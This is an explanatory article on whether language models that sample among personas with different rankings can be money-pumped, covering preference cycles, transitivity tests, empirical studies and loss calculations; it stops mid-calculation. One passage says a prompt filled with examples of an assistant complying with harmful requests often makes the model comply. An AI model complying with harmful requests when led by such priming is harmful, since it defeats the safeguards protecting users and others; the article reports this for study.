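# Money-pump exploitability of language models that sample among personas with different rankings

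## Cycles, money pumps and models that enact many personas

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent when offered, that leaves the agent with the item it started with and less money. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that a rational agent's preferences cannot be cyclic, as they would be if it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. When researchers ask a large language model the same either-or questions many times, each time in a new conversation, the majority answers sometimes form such a cycle. This may happen because the model enacts many characters, each with a consistent ranking, just as an electorate's majority preferences can be cyclic even when every voter's ranking is consistent. Whether a trader could take money from such a model depends mainly on whether one character lasts through a conversation or the model can change characters between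 offers.

### Preferences, rankings and cycles

Here, an agent prefers A to B if it picks A when it has to choose between the two. Unlike the everyday sense of "preference", this definition assumes nothing about feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices in this way, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not follow him, but for language models the narrow sense is the safe one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) also use it in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, which studies the repeated choices of seven models that anyone can download. By "preference" they mean only that a model behaves as if some ordering produced its choices.

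An agent's preferences rank a set of options if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If both hold, one can list a finite set of options from best to worst, with ties allowed, and assign each a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher number. Economists call this assignment a utility function.

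If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences form a cycle and can't be represented by a ranked list or by numbers, because A would have to rank above itself and have a number higher than its own.

A single agent can have cyclic preferences about something as ordinary as sugar in coffee. *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson's philosophical defence of the view that cyclic preferences are irrational, gives an example. Suppose you have a sweet tooth and can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. When you can't taste a difference, you prefer less sugar. You therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

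### The ordinary money pump

In the standard illustration, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the example to an idea of Frank Ramsey's from the 1920s. The collector would pay 10 cents to swap any stamp for one she prefers. She walks into a shop carrying A.

1. The dealer offers C for A plus 10 cents. She prefers C, so she accepts.
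2. He offers B for C plus 10 cents. She accepts.
3. He offers A for B plus 10 cents. She accepts again, and now holds the stamp she came in with, 30 cents poorer.

The 10 cents is the fee, and one full trip round the cycle is a lap. The dealer can start another lap after each one. This works only if the collector will pay some fee for each preferred swap, however many swaps she has already made, and critics have questioned that assumption.

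It also works only on someone who considers one offer at a time. Suppose the collector knows that exactly three offers are coming. She can work out that if she holds B she will pay to get A, so accepting the second swap would leave her with A after paying three fees. She would rather keep C, so she stops after the first swap, having paid one fee for a stamp she prefers to the one she brought.

*Money-Pump Arguments* answers this by changing the order of the offers. The dealer first asks the collector to pay a small fee to keep stamp A and end the trading. If she refuses, he offers her B in exchange for A. If she refuses that too, he offers her C in exchange for A, and she can still decline and keep A for free. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take C over A at the last step, and so would take B over C at the step before. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with B.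 She prefers A to B even after paying the fee, so her foresight leads her to pay it.

Both versions assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed from the first offer to the last. *Money-Pump Arguments* makes this assumption explicit. Few people would dispute it for a stamp collector over one afternoon, but it is the assumption most in doubt for a language model.

### Three personas and a cycle that none of them has

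A persona is a character that a language model enacts. For the purpose of trading, treat each persona as having one consistent ranking of the options. A persona mixture is a set of personas together with the probability that the model enacts each one. The simplest mixture that makes trouble has three personas, each with probability 1/3:

| Persona's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
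| A-B-C | A | B | A |
| B-C-A | B | B | C |
| C-A-B | A | C | C |
| Share of pooled choices | A: 2/3 | B: 2/3 | C: 2/3 |

If a researcher asks "A or B?" in 900 separate conversations, the A-B-C persona answers about 300 of them and picks A. The C-A-B persona answers about 300 more and also picks A, because it ranks A above B. Only the B-C-A persona picks B, so A gets about 600 answers, or 2/3. Likewise, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Choices added together across many conversations are called pooled choices, and this pattern of majorities is a pooled cycle. Each persona agrees with two of the three majorities and disagrees with the third.

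This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with personas in place of voters. Chawla and colleagues trace the observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. Condorcet formalised it in 1785, and in 1954 Kenneth May extended it to choices that involve chance, the case that fits a language model.

The cycle does not require equal probabilities. In this mixture, only the B-C-A persona prefers B to A, so the share for A over B is one minus that persona's probability. The other two links work the same way, so the cycle appears whenever every persona has a probability below half. For example, probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent for the personas in the table, from top to bottom, still give a cycle, with majorities of 65, 75 and 60 percent. If the A-B-C persona's probability rises to 60 percent, the cycle disappears because the pooled choices follow that persona's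 ranking.

Disagreement alone does not guarantee a cycle either. If every voter in a large electorate ranks three options at random, with all rankings equally likely, a cycle occurs only about 9 percent of the time. But Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that under a fairly general model of random rankings, with at least three people ranking, the chance of at least one cycle among the options approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of options grows. They were studying the people whose judgments developers use to train models. Developers commonly fit a reward model, a program that gives each possible response a single score, to those judgments. Liu and colleagues showed that no such scores can reproduce the majority preferences if those preferences contain a cycle. A cycle can therefore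 occur in the training data as well as in the finished model's answers.

The voting comparison is misleading in one respect, because a language model that samples among personas doesn't take a vote. One persona answers, and the majority appears only in the researcher's tally of answers. A committee that decided every swap by majority vote could go around the cycle and pay each time, because a two-to-one majority would always favor the next swap.

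### Why a language model might carry a mixture of personas

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adopts the usual description of a language model, in which the model turns a prompt into a probability distribution over possible responses and a response is sampled from that distribution. In practice, the model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, the software draws one fragment and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The same question, "A or B?", can therefore get A one time and B another without any change to the model.

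An operator can also turn the randomness off, so that the model always gives its most probable answer. If each question is asked in a fresh conversation, the model in the example would then pick A over B, B over C and C over A every time, as the committee does.

None of this requires personas, since a model could have one ranking and express it noisily. The reason to consider characters is the way developers train these models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, February 2026), written for Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, sets out the idea but disclaims originality for it. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. To continue a story about two colleagues who secretly want the same promotion, it has to model what each of them knows and wants. A model that predicts text well has in effect learned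 to simulate many characters. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that one character, the Assistant, answers users helpfully. On the persona selection model, each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is, so characters who would have given the rewarded answer become more probable and the others less.

Marks and colleagues say that a distribution over personas remains after training, and they deny that the Assistant has to be one coherent persona in all contexts. Chance and the content of the conversation both affect which version of the Assistant appears. The conversation can narrow the distribution a great deal. If a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the model treats them as strong evidence that this Assistant complies with everything, and it often complies as a result.

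In symbols, write π<sub>k</sub> for the probability of persona k in a given context. Then

P(A over B) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> · P<sub>k</sub>(A over B),

where P<sub>k</sub> is the chance that persona k picks A. In the three-persona example this is 1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1 = 2/3. *R$^2$A* (2026), a paper about getting models to play assigned personas, builds on the persona selection model and writes a model's behaviour in the same form, with an integral in place of the sum. It treats the formula as a description of what the model does. Nothing in it requires the network to contain one component that selects a persona and another that acts it out.

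Different personas may share the same ranking of options. Post-training might leave a model with many Assistant personas that differ in their humor but agree about everything a trader could sell them. But there is some evidence that one network can produce quite different rankings under different personas. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a utility score to each task. When a prompt told Google's Gemma-3-27B to play an evil character, its scores had a slight negative correlation, about −0.15, with those of the default Assistant. The researchers assigned these personas by instruction, so it remains unclear whether a model switches between rankings when the prompt stays the same.

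Chawla and colleagues come closer to that. They repeatedly asked models the same questions, varying the wording, order and labels in a controlled way. In one task, a runaway car must hit one of two people. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers argue that a mixture of consistent orderings often explains such patterns better than one noisy ordering, though they acknowledge that nobody has independently confirmed the orderings they infer.

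Marks and colleagues, who proposed the persona picture, write that they are unsure how complete an account it gives. In *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary for general readers, Anthropic is confident that the model captures an important part of how assistants behave now, but unsure whether it will keep doing so as post-training grows. Marks and colleagues also consider several rival accounts. In one, an alien agent sits behind the Assistant and merely plays it. If so, one might expect some underlying set of preferences to show through every persona, but Gilg and colleagues looked for one in their models and found no clear sign of it. In another, a simple routing mechanism swaps personas for a purpose, for instance whenever the user seems bored. This would matter to a trader, since the persona could then change partway through a conversation for reasons other than chance.

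Models also contradict themselves in ways that fit no persona well. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 denying that 3 + 5 = 8 and then affirming it in the same reply. They suspect that the model was badly portraying an Assistant about whom it had learned conflicting evidence. Giving each persona one consistent ranking is therefore an idealisation, but it is the right place to start because it shows that pooled choices can cycle even when no persona is inconsistent. If a trader can take money from a model whose personas are all consistent, there is little reason to expect inconsistent personas to make it safer.

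### Does the cycle give a trader anything to exploit?

The question bears on what advanced AI systems will be like. According to the coherence argument, an agent whose choices fit no single utility function is open to losses that gain it nothing by its own standards. On this argument, capable agents will avoid such losses and so come to act as if they were maximising one utility function. Steve Omohundro linked exploitation to utility in a talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), with circular preference as the simplest weakness. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is another well-known source for the argument, and Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* disputes it.

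A pooled cycle is not enough to show that a model is easy to exploit. The model's choices fit no single utility function, and a two-to-one majority favours every swap the stamp dealer would propose, but those majorities come from separate conversations with one question each. Each preference in the cycle would have 2/3 support whether the model draws a persona once per conversation or again for every answer, so such data can't show which it does.

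A trader needs several answers in a row from the same episode, meaning one conversation or one agentic task (a job in which the model takes many steps on its own), from first input to last action. If personas persist, meaning that the same persona makes every choice in an episode, the trader faces a consistent ranking. The A-B-C persona, holding A, will refuse to swap it for C however often the trader offers. If a different persona can respond to each offer, each swap has some chance of being accepted, and the model may end up paying for a cycle of swaps that none of its personas would have completed alone.

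## Testing whether a pooled cycle could come from consistent personas

A fixed mixture of consistent personas can produce a pooled cycle only if the shares preferring A over B, B over C and C over A add up to no more than 2. A researcher should therefore measure these shares and check their sum before offering a model any trades. Researchers have run tests of this general kind on a few dozen models, and much of the apparent conflict among their results comes from differences in what they tested.

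### Collecting the choices

The share of A over B is the fraction of conversations in which the model picks A when it must choose between them. Each question should go into a new conversation, because earlier answers affect later ones when they are in the prompt. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, had twelve models choose between simple gambles, with and without a record of their ten latest choices in the prompt. The average model's majority choices fitted a single ranking in about 23 of 30 sets of choices without the record, and in about 11 with it.

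Researchers also need to balance the order of the options. If they ask "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", a model that always picks the first option will answer A, B and C, which is a cycle caused only by the order. If they ask each question equally often in both orders, this model will pick each option in a pair half the time.

The order of the options, the wording of the prompt and the labels can all bias answers, and Chawla and colleagues tried to control for all three. For each of four tasks, they took 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. They asked about every pair in both orders, under four differently worded system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's question), with random letters as labels.

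A single query can also give the shares for a prompt, without sampling error, if the model has to answer with a single token (the fragment of text it produces at each step), such as "1" or "2". Software can then read the probability of each answer before drawing one. However, this method requires the model to answer before it has reasoned in writing.

### Three conditions on the shares

Write P(AB) for the share of A over B. Since the model must pick one of the two, P(BA) = 1 − P(AB).

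The mildest condition is weak stochastic transitivity. If most choices favour A over B, and most favour B over C, then at least half must favour A over C:

P(AB) > 1/2 and P(BC) > 1/2 imply P(AC) ≥ 1/2.

This has to hold for every three options, whichever of them one calls A, B and C. Any pooled cycle violates it.

Strong stochastic transitivity asks for more. If P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least one half, then

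P(AC) ≥ max(P(AB), P(BC)).

If A beats B and B beats C, the gap between A and C should be wider than either of the other two gaps, so the choice between A and C should be at least as lopsided as the other two choices. The usual models of a single noisy ordering have this property. They give each option a fixed score, add the same kind of random noise to each score, and pick the option with the higher total. In the best-known one, the Bradley–Terry model, the share of A over B is e<sup>θ<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>θ<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>θ<sub>B</sub></sup>), where θ is an option's score.

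The mixture-of-rankings test asks whether any persona mixture at all could have produced the shares. For three options the condition is

1 ≤ P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CA) ≤ 2.

It follows from a fact about single rankings. Take the three links of the cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A. No ranking satisfies all three, since that would be a cycle. No ranking violates all three either, since that would be the same cycle run backwards. So every ranking satisfies one link or two. A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B satisfy two, and A-C-B, B-A-C and C-B-A satisfy one. The sum of the three shares is the average of these ones and twos, weighted by the probability of each persona:

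P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CA) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> n<sub>k</sub>,

where n<sub>k</sub> is the number of links that persona k satisfies. An average of ones and twos can't be below 1 or above 2. A persona that sometimes flips a coin changes nothing, because coin flips contribute 1.5.

Conversely, if the sum lies between 1 and 2, some mixture of rankings produces exactly those shares. According to *Transitivity of Preferences* by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, checking every set of three options is enough when there are up to five options. Larger sets need further conditions.

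### Four worked cases

| P(AB) | P(BC) | P(CA) | Sum | Weak test | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | fails | passes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | fails | fails |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | passes | fails |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | passes | passes |

The three-persona example from the previous section, with shares of 2/3 each, only just passes. Every persona in that mixture satisfies two of the three links, the most a consistent ranking allows, so the sum is as high as it can go. A fixed mixture of consistent personas can therefore never have all three shares above 2/3. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a thesis adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always agrees to meet at the nearest of three places. She follows the same sensible rule every time, but her choices over the three days form a cycle in which each place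 is preferred to the next by two to one.

Shares of 0.9 each sum to 2.7, so consistent personas alone can't explain them. One possible explanation is a persona whose own preferences are cyclic. Song and colleagues tested for this with gambles that the psychologist Amos Tversky designed in 1969 to reveal cyclic preferences. Each gamble in the series offers a slightly better chance of winning than the one before, and a slightly smaller prize. Someone who takes the larger prize when the chances look about equal, and otherwise takes the better chance, will prefer each gamble to the next, but the last to the first. Across 20 models and 6,000 triples of gambles, Song and colleagues counted 222 cycles in this direction and 108 in the opposite one. Coin flipping would have produced about as many of each, so at least some of these models seem to follow something like Tversky's rule.

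The question itself may also affect which persona answers. Suppose that "A or B?" always brings out the A-B-C persona, "B or C?" the B-C-A persona, and "C or A?" the C-A-B persona. Each share is then 1 and the sum is 3, even though every persona is consistent. Failing the test therefore rules out consistent personas whose probabilities stay the same from one question to the next, but it doesn't prove that any persona has cyclic preferences.

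The sampling settings can also push the sum above 2. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the software draws an answer. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so for a one-token answer, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1. The three-persona shares then rise from 2/3 to 4/5, and the sum rises from 2 to 2.4. Always taking the most likely answer raises the sum to 3.

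A model can have no pooled cycle and still fail the mixture test, as the third row of the table shows. The majorities in that row fit the order A-B-C, with a tie between A and C, but no mixture of rankings can produce these shares. Only 10 percent of the persona probability can belong to personas that rank B over A, and only 10 percent to personas that rank C over B. At least 80 percent must therefore belong to personas that rank A over B and B over C, and so pick A over C. The observed share is only 50 percent.

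All four rows fail the strong test, including the last, which passes the other two tests. In that row, P(AC) is 0.7, below the 0.9 for A over B. A single ordering can produce exactly these shares if the noise is larger for some options than for others. If the noise is bell-shaped, the noise on C must be between six and seven times as large as the noise on A or B. Failing the strong test is therefore weak evidence for several personas and no evidence of a cycle.

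### Cycles that arise by chance

An indifferent model also produces cycles. If it is equally likely to choose either item in every pair, the majority for each of the three pairs in a triple is a coin toss. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so about a quarter of all triples will cycle, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce this. With fifty items, there are 19,600 triples, so the model would show about 4,900 cycles.

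For this reason, Regenwetter and colleagues reject the common practice of counting cycles. They instead test whether the shares violate the mixture condition by more than sampling error would explain. When they reanalysed Tversky's main experiment, only one of the eight participants violated the condition significantly, even though Tversky had selected them because they seemed prone to cycles. They then tested 18 students on three sets of gambles each. Two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the condition significantly, and both came from the same student.

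The true sum in the three-persona example is exactly at the limit of 2, so sampling error will push the measured sum above 2 in about half of all experiments. To reject a mixture of consistent personas at the usual 5 percent level, a researcher would need a measured sum above roughly 2.3 with 20 choices per pair, as in the student experiment, or above 2.05 with 900 choices per pair.

### Evidence that one ordering is not enough

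Chawla and colleagues used the strong test on seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models judged which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. For each model and task, the researchers measured how far the shares fell short of strong stochastic transitivity on average, and compared this with data they simulated from a single noisy ordering.

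The real shortfall was larger in all 28 combinations of model and task, even when the researchers looked at one prompt and one presentation order at a time. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to about 0.09, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. A difference of 0.0002 in an average share can be statistically significant but too small to matter to a trader.

They then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, each with its own scores and its own chance of answering by coin flip. They summarised the result as an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π<sub>k</sub> ln π<sub>k</sub>). This equals 1 if one ordering has all the probability, 3 if three share it equally, and about 2.9 for probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. An asterisk marks fits that failed the researchers' convergence checks.

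| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Most entries are well above 1, which is the main evidence for several orderings. But eight of the 28 equal 1.0, and the strong test rejected a single ordering in those cases too, so a mixture doesn't explain the intransitivity there. Other entries are close to the maximum of five, but on artificial data the method recovered up to four orderings well and did worse with five.

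Predicting held-out data is a better check. Chawla and colleagues hid every comparison for a fifth of the pairs, fitted their models to the rest, and predicted the hidden shares. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. It gained most on half-lives and the car dilemmas, and little or nothing on jokes and city populations. OLMo 3 7B has an effective number of 4.9 on city populations, so a high effective number doesn't guarantee that the extra orderings improve prediction.

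Some of these orderings are also probably not personas. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering of the 50 cities by population places Denver 41st, but two others, with a combined probability of 41 percent, place it third. This looks more like patchy knowledge of Denver than different personas, and the researchers call it structured confusion. The orderings for the car dilemmas are more naturally read as differences in values, since human answers to the same dilemmas split into a main ordering that protects children and pregnant women and a less common one that protects doctors and executives.

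Two features of the design allow other explanations. First, half of the prompts gave the model a role, such as professional comedian. The researchers ran the strong test separately for each prompt, but their fitted mixture has no term for the prompt, so some of the orderings may come from the prompts rather than from personas that the model samples at random. Second, the published algorithm draws two letters as labels for each pair before it goes through the prompts and orders. If the code does the same, a bias toward one letter would shift every answer about that pair in the same direction, and repetition would not average it out. The researchers describe a check for this but did not run it. They acknowledge that correlated noise, which moves the scores of several items together, could also look like a mixture in their data.

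### Evidence that a fixed mixture often fails

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the mixture condition directly, and most of their data failed it. They asked five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick), all with reasoning turned off, which of two short descriptions of wrongdoing was worse. Each description violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty. The descriptions came from an earlier study, and the researchers used its severity ratings to sort them into six sets. They presented the pairs in each set in both orders, which gave 60 choice sets of 21 pairs across the five models, and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly.

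Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways. For each of the 60 sets, the researchers used a computer to search for a weighting of these rankings that would reproduce the 21 pairwise shares. A mixture of rankings could have produced 13 of the sets: five each for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, three for Grok, and none for Gemini or Llama. The majorities fitted a single order in 36 sets, but every choice followed one order with a probability of at least 0.9 in only eight.

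Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking of the principles or which violations of transitivity occurred in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst kind of wrong to the second least bad.

After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test. Gemini passed the mixture test although none of its 12 sets had done so. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact, meaning a pattern that the averaging creates. They also write that the averaged rankings match none of the individual sets, but their own results include an exception, since they list GPT-5.2's averaged ranking for its fourth severity level, in both orders.

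The arithmetic shows why averaging favours the mixture test. If every set has a sum between 1 and 2, so does the average, so pooling can't turn passes into a failure. But sums of 2.3 and 1.4 average 1.85, which hides the set that failed. With the weak test, pooling can mislead in either direction. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which it creates a cycle:

| | P(AB) | P(BC) | P(CA) | Sum | Weak test | Mixture test |
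|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 | passes | passes |
| Another set | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | passes | fails |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.85 | fails | passes |

The majorities follow A-B-C in one set and B-C-A in the other, so neither set contains a cycle. The average of the two sets does contain a cycle, and it also passes the mixture test. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the model draws personas at random, though it actually responds differently to two kinds of prompt. A trader who always used the same prompt would find no cycle.

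### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about the term "random utility model". Chawla and colleagues, who reject such models, mean one ordering with independent noise of the same kind on every option. Wasson and colleagues, who find that a "general random utility model" usually fails, let the options' scores vary together in any way, which amounts to a mixture of rankings. The two negative results therefore concern different models. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues favour is a random utility model in the wider sense, so if a set of choices fails Wasson and colleagues' test, that mixture can't fit it exactly either.

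The two groups also set different standards. Chawla and colleagues show that several orderings often predict better than one, which can be true even if no mixture fits exactly. Wasson and colleagues require an exact fit. Because they read probabilities directly, they have no sampling error to allow for, and they count even a tiny excess as a failure. Suppose a model chooses A over B with probability 0.99, B over C with 0.99, and A over C with 0.97. It ranks the options very decisively, but it chooses C over A with probability 0.03, so the probabilities around the cycle sum to 2.01 and exceed the limit of 2. At least three of the sets in which every choice followed one order with a probability of 0.9 or more failed the mixture test. The count of 13 in 60 therefore makes the models look more disorderly than they are. It would help to know by how much each set failed.

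The mixture test is also harder to pass with more options. With three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of shares pass. With five, about 5 percent pass, according to *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025). The fraction keeps shrinking as options are added, so the test is hard to pass with seven moral principles.

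That earlier study by Song and colleagues found very few violations. They gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models five sets of five gambles in six formats, for a total of 60,000 choices. For each model, set and format, they compared the weak condition and the mixture condition with an alternative that allowed any shares. Of the 600 comparisons, 11 gave substantial evidence against the condition being tested, ten of them against the mixture condition. All 11 came from models that Meta had tuned for chat or for following instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

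Passing the mixture test is weaker evidence of consistent personas than it looks. In their 2026 study of 20 models, Song and colleagues counted a set of choices as a violation only if the data favoured the alternative by a factor of more than about three, so doubtful cases were not counted as violations. They also merged the two presentation orders, which makes a model that picks by position look like one that picks at random. Three shares of one half sum to 1.5, which passes the mixture test comfortably. Song and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The average number of sets that passed rose from 25.2 of 30 at temperature 0.2 to 28.1 at temperature 2.0, and they attribute the rise to shares drifting toward one half. Base models, which have had only pre-training, passed the mixture test more often than tuned models but fitted a single order less often, as one would expect if many of their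 answers were close to guesses.

It is harder to tell how much the choice of models matters, because Chawla and colleagues and Wasson and colleagues tested no models in common. Reasoning may play a part, since Wasson and colleagues turned it off, while several of Chawla and colleagues' models reasoned before answering. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites experiments by Tak and colleagues in which models that spent extra tokens on reasoning obeyed the standard axioms of rational choice substantially better. But DeepSeek-R1 14B, one of the models that reasoned in Chawla and colleagues' experiments, has the highest effective number of orderings on the car dilemmas, so reasoning does not reliably reduce a model to one ranking.

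On balance, the evidence against a single ordering with uniform noise is good, but the evidence for replacing it with a fixed mixture of consistent personas is much weaker. Wasson and colleagues' results suggest that the personas' probabilities or rankings shift with the question and the order of the options. Someone planning to trade with a particular model should keep the data for each prompt and option order separate, add up the shares within each, and note how far any sum exceeds 2. If a cycle appears only after pooling, the trader would have to change prompts between offers to exploit it.

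### What pooled shares leave out

Passing the test shows only that consistent personas could have produced the shares. Suppose that half the conversations go to a persona that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half go to a persona with the reverse cycle. Every share is then one half and the sum is 1.5, so the model passes even though neither persona has a consistent ranking.

Psychologists have debated a related weakness in experiments with people. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected that Regenwetter and colleagues' approach assumes a new random draw from the mixture at every choice, but a person who answers hundreds of questions in one sitting may well keep the same preferences for a while. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, answered that Birnbaum's tests of this assumption had unknown error rates and that their results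 did not replicate within participants.

With language models, a researcher can avoid the dispute by asking each question in a new conversation, so that nothing carries over from one answer to the next. But such data can't show how long a persona lasts. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture that redraws the ordering for each comparison, an assumption their data can't test. Estimating the redraw rate r, the probability that a model draws a new persona before the next offer, requires several choices from the same episode.

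## Calculating the loss when a persona lasts and when it is redrawn

How much a trader can take from the model depends mostly on the redraw rate r. In the three-persona example, a trader who makes 30 offers collects an average of one fee if the persona never changes and 20 fees if the model redraws it every time. Calculating the cases in between only requires tracking the held item's rank for the current persona.

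### The rules of the trade

The personas rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and each has probability 1/3. The model starts with C. The trader offers B for C, then A for B, then C for A, and then repeats the cycle, charging one fee per swap. If the model refuses, the trader repeats the offer. All the personas spend from the same account.

A persona accepts whenever it prefers the offered item to the one it holds, so the fee must be smaller than the least that any persona would pay for a preferred item. We also assume that personas make no mistakes and consider each offer on its own, as the stamp collector did at first. Real models may break both assumptions, which would change the loss.

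### One persona throughout

With r = 0, the model draws a persona once and keeps it for the whole episode.

| Persona | Swaps it accepts | Fees paid | Item it ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | C for B, then B for A | 2 | A |
| B-C-A | C for B | 1 | B |
| C-A-B | none | 0 | C |

The average loss is one fee however long the trader keeps trying, because each persona stops trading once it has its favourite item.

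These trades are purchases, not a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* counts an agent as pumped if it ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, and the A-B-C persona could not have had A for free. It did overpay, since swapping C directly for A would have cost one fee instead of two, but it would still rather have A after paying both fees than go back to C.

The same reasoning limits the loss for any number of items. A persona accepts only swaps that move it up its own ranking, so it never returns to an item it has given up, and with n items it pays at most n − 1 fees. Many personas will pay less. For example, a persona with the ranking A-C-B would refuse to swap C for B, so it would never reach the offer of A, its first choice.

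### A new persona for every offer

With r = 1, the model draws a persona before each offer. Whichever item it holds, two of the three personas rank the next one higher, so it accepts with probability 2/3. Each swap takes 1.5 offers on average. A lap of three swaps therefore costs 3 fees and takes an average of 4.5 offers.

Thirty offers bring in 20 fees on average, or between six and seven laps. Nothing in the personas' rankings stops the trading, so it continues until the trader gives up or the account is empty.

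Now the model is being pumped. After a full lap it holds C again but has paid three fees, and all three personas rank this below refusing every swap. After only two swaps, it has paid two fees and holds A instead of C. The A-B-C persona prefers this to refusing, but the other two would rather have C and the money. A cautious calculation counts all fees from completed laps as losses, but allows that the one or two fees left over may have bought something.

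Equal probabilities aren't essential. With the earlier mixture of 40, 35 and 25 percent, whose shares are 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60, a lap takes

1/0.65 + 1/0.75 + 1/0.60 ≈ 4.54 offers.

The fastest possible average lap is 4.5 for any mixture of consistent personas that the model redraws independently. The three shares can't add up to more than 2, and the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when each share is 2/3. If a trader averages a faster lap of a three-item cycle over many laps, the model isn't redrawing independently from a fixed mixture of consistent personas. One of its personas might have cyclic preferences, for example.

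### Always giving the most likely answer

Suppose the operator sets the model to always give its most likely answer, and a separate program tracks the held item and presents each offer in a new conversation. For every offer in the example, accepting has probability 2/3, so the model accepts them all. A lap takes three offers, and 30 offers cost 30 fees.

Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* builds a case like this with four rankings. A-B-C has probability 0.4, and B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A have 0.2 each. The total probability of the rankings that place A over B is then 0.6, and it is the same for B over C and for C over A. The model outputs "yes" all three times when asked whether it would pay a small price for the preferred item in each pair.

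Goldstein thinks that sampling makes matters worse, but this is only partly true: it lets a trader pump more models, but doesn't make them lose money faster. A model that always gives its most likely answer can be led round a cycle only if the pooled choices contain one, whereas under sampling, according to Goldstein, two rankings are enough. In Goldstein's example, a model that samples a ranking for every offer accepts 60 percent of offers and needs five per lap of the cycle, while one that always gives the most likely answer needs three.

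All this assumes the model has no memory of its earlier trades. Goldstein acknowledges that a model that sees its previous answers in the same conversation could choose consistently with them, so the calculation for isolated prompts doesn't apply to a single long episode.

### When the persona sometimes changes

When r is between 0 and 1, we can calculate the loss by tracking whether the current persona ranks the held item at the bottom, in the middle or at the top.

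A persona holding its bottom item swaps it for its middle item, and one holding its middle item swaps it for its top item. A persona holding its top item refuses to swap.

Each item ranks first for one persona, second for another and third for the remaining one, so after a redraw, whichever item the model holds is equally likely to rank first, second or third.

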